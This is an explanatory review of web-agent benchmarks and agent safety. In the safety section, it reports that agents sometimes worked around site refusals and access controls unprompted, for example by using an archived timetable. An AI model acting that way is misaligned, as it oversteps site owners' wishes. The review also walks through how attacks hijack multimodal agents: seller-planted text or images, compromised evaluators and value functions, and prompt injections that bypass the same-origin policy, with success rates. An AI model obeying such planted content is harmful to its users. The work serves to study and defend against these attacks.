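A single Qwen3.6-27B agent had a perfect rate of 8.5% on Odysseys and took a median of 162 minutes per task. When Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, managed Qwen3.6-27B agents, the rate rose to 34.0% and the median time fell to 110 minutes. The rate was still 32.0% when Qwen3.6-27B managed copies of itself, so most of the gain in the rate came from dividing up the work.

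The method helped less elsewhere. On hard Odysseys tasks the perfect rate rose only from 1.8% to 9.2%. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 shorter tasks on live websites, it rose from 52.2% to 55.6%, and the median time went up from 18.5 to 33.6 minutes. Most of those tasks have steps that must be done in sequence, so extra agents have little to do.

Koh and colleagues describe tree search as a special case of this approach. Both try alternatives and drop the ones that fail, but the manager does so for whole subtasks instead of single clicks.

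### Are the short benchmarks nearly saturated?

A benchmark is saturated when scores are so high that it no longer separates good models from better ones. Jang and colleagues say frontier models are close to this point on short, single-site tasks. Koh and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that models were "saturating many of these benchmarks".

The figures they give come from OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks on a Linux desktop. GPT-5.4 scored 75.0% and Opus 4.6 scored 72.7%, compared with 72.4% for people. GPT-5.4 still failed a quarter of the tasks, so the benchmark wasn't quite saturated, but scores kept rising. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) cites 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark.

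Results on short web tasks also support the claim. Müller of Browser Use, which builds browser agents, reports 97% on Online-Mind2Web in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*. Steel, which maintains rankings of agents, lists a top score of 98.5% on WebVoyager, another live-web benchmark. The top score it lists on WebArena is 74.3%, a little below the 78% that people achieved.

VisualWebArena is the obvious test for Koh's own work, but neither of Koh's 2026 papers reports a score on it, and the 26.4% from tree search is too old to represent current models. The claim is well supported for Online-Mind2Web and WebVoyager and fairly well supported for OSWorld, but these papers don't establish it for VisualWebArena.

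### Newer models on long tasks

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 are no longer the strongest models, and the closest evidence on their successors comes from other benchmarks. *OSWorld 2.0* has 108 long tasks, about 70% of which take a person more than an hour. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard, completing 44.3% of the tasks in full and scoring 77.7% with partial credit. As in Odysseys, agents do most of a long job but often miss part of it.

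OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol leads Browser Use's own test of 180 long tasks on live websites, with 81.3 points out of 100. That score includes partial credit, so the most comparable Odysseys figure is Opus 4.6's average rubric score of 68.9%, not its perfect rate. The two tests use different tasks and judges, so the gap between these scores doesn't measure progress between the two models.

*OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark from November, shows that progress has been uneven. All three frontier models it covers beat people on Linux, but the best results were 33.5 points below people on iOS and 25.6 points below on macOS. Users might not notice some of the failures. One agent submitted the same bank transfer twice, and another made five travel bookings but duplicated one and left another out.

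### What Koh and co-authors say about the pace

In the Odysseys paper, Jang and colleagues cite the time horizon from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It measures the length of tasks that an agent can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. Both the draft and the final version say that the time horizon grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. Only the draft gives the rate, a doubling roughly every seven months with signs of acceleration, which works out to a factor of about 3.3 per year (2^(12/7)).

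METR's study is about software tasks, so its doubling time may not hold for websites. Jang and colleagues use it as background and don't extend the trend into the future. They add that agents in April 2026 still couldn't reliably complete work that takes a person many hours or days.

When Koh and co-authors predict progress, they don't give dates. In 2024 they noticed that people often failed VisualWebArena tasks by abandoning a long search or not checking every product page, and suggested that strong agents could surpass people at such work. In 2026 they expected success rates "to continue to compound" as the underlying models improve. They also think training managers and agents to work together would bring substantial further gains, but they haven't tested this.

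## What could go wrong when agents act, and how should safety be measured before deployment?

An agent that acts on websites can make an irreversible mistake. Its user can also direct it to do something harmful, or a third party can manipulate it through the pages it reads. Koh and co-authors discuss all three risks, but they have built a separate test only for manipulation.

### The ethics statements

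In the VisualWebArena paper, Koh and colleagues warned that agents could do more harm than ordinary language models without careful safeguards. They called their agents research prototypes that weren't ready for practical use, "especially in high risk domains". The only harmful behaviour they named was bias against some groups of people.

Koh and colleagues were more specific about misuse in the tree search paper later that year. They mentioned automated attacks on web services, as well as phishing, in which criminals trick people into handing over passwords or money. In 2026, Jang and colleagues also listed phishing, along with scraping (automatically collecting) personal information and evading access controls. They asked developers to respect websites' terms of service and robots.txt, a file where site owners list the pages automated programs should avoid.

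Jang and colleagues' concern about access controls came from their own results. When a page failed to load properly or a site refused access, agents sometimes found another route to the information without being told to. Working around a loading fault is usually harmless, but working around a refusal may go against the site owner's wishes. Jang and colleagues present this behaviour as a strength in their analysis and as a possible route to misuse in their ethics statement. Their scoring doesn't penalise it, since the agent that used an archived yoga timetable still got 100%. A benchmark could count these workarounds separately to show developers how often an agent ignores a refusal.

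Other parts of the statements barely changed. In both years the researchers expected agents to help people with disabilities or limited technical skills, and urged developers to consider the effects on employment. They still declined to endorse deployment in 2026, although by then their strongest agents ran on commercial models with built-in computer-use abilities.

### Actions that can't be undone

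To backtrack during tree search, the software resets the test site and replays earlier actions. Koh and colleagues avoided the browser's back button because it can lose typed text and the agent's position on the page.

The agent can return to the product page, but neither method cancels an order it has placed at a real shop. Search makes accidental orders more likely, because the agent finds out where an action leads by carrying it out. If "place order" is one of its five options, it may buy the item in order to evaluate that option.

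Koh and colleagues call these actions "destructive" and suggest several safeguards, none of which they tested:

- A classifier could predict which actions are destructive, so that the search can skip them.
- Developers who know a site could write rules that put certain pages off limits.
- A world model, which predicts the result of an action, could let the agent simulate the action first.

Hand-written rules are probably the most reliable option on a familiar site, but an agent on the open web will visit many sites that nobody has written rules for. A classifier could cover those sites, but the user can lose money if it fails to flag even one order. A world model would have to predict how an unfamiliar site responds, including changes that don't appear on any page.

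Koh and colleagues also suggest building the constraint into the value function. But in their algorithm, the value function scores a page only after the agent has taken the action that leads there, so the check would come too late to prevent that action.

Blocking destructive actions doesn't help when the user wants the agent to buy something. The agent then has to place the order exactly once, and agents don't always manage this, as the duplicated bank transfer in *OS-Omni* showed. An obvious safeguard is for the agent to ask the user for confirmation before ordering.

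### Which actions the benchmarks cover

VisualWebArena includes many consequential actions because nothing done on its self-hosted sites affects real customers. Its tasks include buying the cheapest red blanket in a category, posting pictures in suitable forums, changing the price of a car listing and blocking another user.

The scoring mostly checks whether the requested change happened. For the blanket task, the program opens the latest order and checks the product and colour. An agent that ordered the wrong blanket first and then the right one would pass, although a real customer would have paid for both. The benchmark therefore lets agents make costly mistakes but doesn't reliably count them.

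Odysseys runs on live websites, so Jang and colleagues designed its tasks around browsing, searching and comparing. An agent may put items in a cart, but the tasks aren't meant to involve completing purchases or submitting forms. This protects real businesses from test runs, but Odysseys therefore can't be used to test whether an agent will pay for the right hotel after 80 steps of planning a trip.

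### A seller who controls one listing

Neither benchmark deliberately exposes agents to hostile content. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), which Koh co-authored, adds 200 adversarial tasks to VisualWebArena. In these tasks, an honest user makes an ordinary request and an attacker tries to make the agent do something else.

The attacker is another user of the site, such as a seller, who can change only one piece of text or one image in their own content, depending on the test. The attacker can't alter the user's request, the agent's software or the rest of the site. The image covers less than 5% of the page, and the changes must be too slight for a person to notice.

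In one example, the user wants the agent to add the latest white headphones to the cart, and the attacker wants it to leave a positive comment on the attacker's product first. A program checks whether the comment exists. Other attackers want the agent to get a fact wrong, such as an item's price or colour. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal.

The highest rate was 67%, for an agent based on GPT-4V. With GPT-4o, the rate in the same set-up was 31%. That set-up favoured the attacker, because the agent relied on a separate captioning model whose parameters are public. The results for GPT-4o varied a lot with what the attacker could change and how the agent processed images:

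| What the attacker changed | How the agent processed images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Screenshot | 40% |
| One image | Screenshot and captions from a public model | 31% |
| One image | Screenshot and captions from GPT-4o itself | 19% |
| One image | Screenshot only | 10% |

These rates measure how often attacks succeed once an agent has reached the attacker's content, not how often they would succeed in everyday use, where many agents would never reach it. Wu and colleagues chose tasks that a GPT-4V agent could complete without interference and started every run at the point where the agent would come across that content, which is a sensible way to test resistance.

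### Following an attack through the agent

An agent often has several components, and an overall success rate doesn't show which of them let the attack through. Wu and colleagues' Agent Robustness Evaluation framework treats the agent as a directed graph. Each component is a node, and an edge connects two components when the output of one is the input of the other. Every edge e has a weight, which measures how much adversarial influence passes along it:

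λ(e) = E[AdvIn(c)], with c drawn from p_e

Here c is whatever passes along the edge, such as a caption or an action, and p_e describes how often each value of c occurs, given any attacks on earlier components. AdvIn(c) is the highest attack success rate that c could cause if the attacker didn't interfere with any later component. Wu and colleagues assume a deterministic environment, so AdvIn(c) is 1 if c could lead to the attacker's goal and 0 otherwise. The weight is then the share of runs in which c could lead to that goal.

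Their example has a captioner that passes descriptions to a policy model, the model that chooses the actions. Suppose 80% of the captions push the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows half of those:

```
Web page --1.0--> Captioner --0.8--> Policy model --0.4--> Action
```

The edge after the captioner has a weight of 0.8, because a policy model that always followed the captions would carry out the attacker's goal in 80% of runs. The actual policy model blocks half of the attacks that reach it, so the next edge has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

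In the actual test with the public captioner, the weights were 0.92 and 0.31. The captioner stopped few attacks, and GPT-4o stopped about two thirds of the rest. When GPT-4o wrote the captions itself, the weights were 0.38 and 0.19. Far fewer captions carried the attack, partly because the attacker no longer had access to the captioner's parameters, but GPT-4o stopped only half of the remaining attacks. Developers could use such weights to decide which component to strengthen.

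### When extra checks backfire

Wu and colleagues then tested two additions that make agents more capable by using more computation. The first was an evaluator, a model that reviews a finished attempt. If it rejects the attempt, it writes feedback and the agent tries once more. The second was the value function from tree search, used to compare three possible actions one step ahead.

Without either addition, the attack success rate was 31%.

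| Added component | Rate if the attack doesn't reach it | Rate if the attack does reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 25% | 36% |
| Value function | 26% | 38% |

The evaluator rejected some hijacked attempts when the attack didn't reach it. It accepted hijacked first attempts in 18% of runs and hijacked second attempts in another 7%, for a total of 25%. When the attack did reach the evaluator, the first-attempt rate rose to 21% and the second-attempt rate to 15%, and the evaluator sometimes rejected legitimate attempts and wrote feedback that promoted the attacker's goal.

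The value function failed in a similar way, giving high scores to actions that served the attacker, so the search chose them. Search also considers actions that the policy model would rarely choose by itself, which gives an attacker more opportunities. When Wu and colleagues attacked only the value function or only the evaluator, the attack succeeded 8% of the time in each case.

Wu and colleagues describe the rises from 31% as relative increases of 15% for the evaluator and 20% for the value function, though the rounded rates give 16% and 23%. The absolute increases are 5 and 7 percentage points, or about 10 and 14 tasks out of 200. These aren't much larger than the gap of up to 4 points that Wei and colleagues thought a rerun alone could produce on a similar number of ordinary tasks. The 8% results are stronger evidence that the added components can be a weakness, because without an attack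 the agent should almost never carry out the attacker's goal.

The protective effect may also be hard to achieve in practice. Wu and colleagues gave the added component a clean caption, which kept the attack away from it. A real evaluator has to look at the page, including the attacker's content, to judge the agent's work. Koh and colleagues suggest that the value function could enforce safety rules, but an attacker could target the value function too.

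### Which defences helped

Wu and colleagues tested defences on the GPT-4o agent with the public captioner:

- **Warnings.** They instructed the model to ignore hostile instructions and to trust the images if the text conflicted with them. This didn't help, and neither did telling it to stop as soon as it noticed a conflict.
- **Paraphrasing.** GPT-4o reworded the untrusted text before the agent read it. The attack success rate fell only from 31% to 27.5%.
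- **Consistency checks.** GPT-4o described each image separately and replaced any text that conflicted with its description. This brought the rate close to zero.

The consistency check takes a lot of computation, because 70% of the pages in the tests had more than ten images. An attacker could adapt by targeting GPT-4o's own descriptions. Wu and colleagues put the upper limit on a determined attacker's success rate at 38%, the share of those descriptions that carried the attack in the earlier test. A defence that works against a fixed attack may therefore do much worse once attackers know about it.

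The difference between GPT-4V and GPT-4o was larger than the effect of warnings or paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues' best guess, which they didn't test, is that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to prioritize trusted instructions over text from other sources.

### Do the results carry over to current agents?

GPT-4V and GPT-4o are old models, so these attacks may not work on current agents. Most of the newer figures are for prompt injection, in which an attacker places hostile instructions in content the agent reads.

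Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in Odysseys, was still vulnerable to attacks when it was released in February 2026. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's documentation that when the model operated a computer through its screen with extended thinking turned on, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of the attacks succeeded.

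A single-attempt success rate greatly understates what a persistent attacker can do. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.178)^n, which passes 94% after 15 attempts. The measured rate was below that even after 200 attempts, so some test scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others.

Later models did much better. In Anthropic's agent safety tests, Claude Opus 5 improved most at resisting prompt injection, including in browsers. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 after 15 attempts, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, the newer model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test,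 although Anthropic added that it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's figures for successful attacks are also low. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of attacks delivered through outside content, so 2.87% succeeded. That result isn't specific to browsers.

A result of zero out of 129 is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the scenarios were independent and representative. Real attackers can also invent methods that the test doesn't include.

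Outside researchers kept finding weaknesses in 2026. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but in four of the seven, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent bypass that protection. In July, Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reported that four research teams had broken AI agents within ten days, with Claude for Chrome among the targets. Both sets of attacks came before Anthropic published its Opus 5 results, so they don't contradict them.

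The 2024 rates probably overstate how easily the same attacks would hijack the best current agents. But the drop from 67% to 0% doesn't measure progress, because the two tests use different tasks and attacks. The newer tests of planted instructions are also weak evidence about attacks that use slightly altered images. Running current agents on Wu and colleagues' 200 tasks, with attacks adapted to the new models, would settle this directly.

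### What to test before deployment

Wu and colleagues call for new adversarial tasks as agents become more capable, and stronger attacks as defences improve. Tasks for current agents should be long, include purchases and account changes, and run on sites that researchers can reset. Scoring should check that the agent completed the requested action and count any unwanted ones, such as placing a second order.

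Developers should test an agent in the setting where people will use it. Opus 4.6's perfect result in a restricted coding environment would have been a poor predictor of its safety when operating a computer through the screen. Developers should also report results for repeated attacks, with and without safeguards. Anthropic did some of this for its Chrome extension, using an automated attacker that tries and combines known techniques. For Opus 4.5, improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%.

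Misuse by the agent's own user needs a separate test. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 was among the best models at resisting prompt injection, but that without the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.
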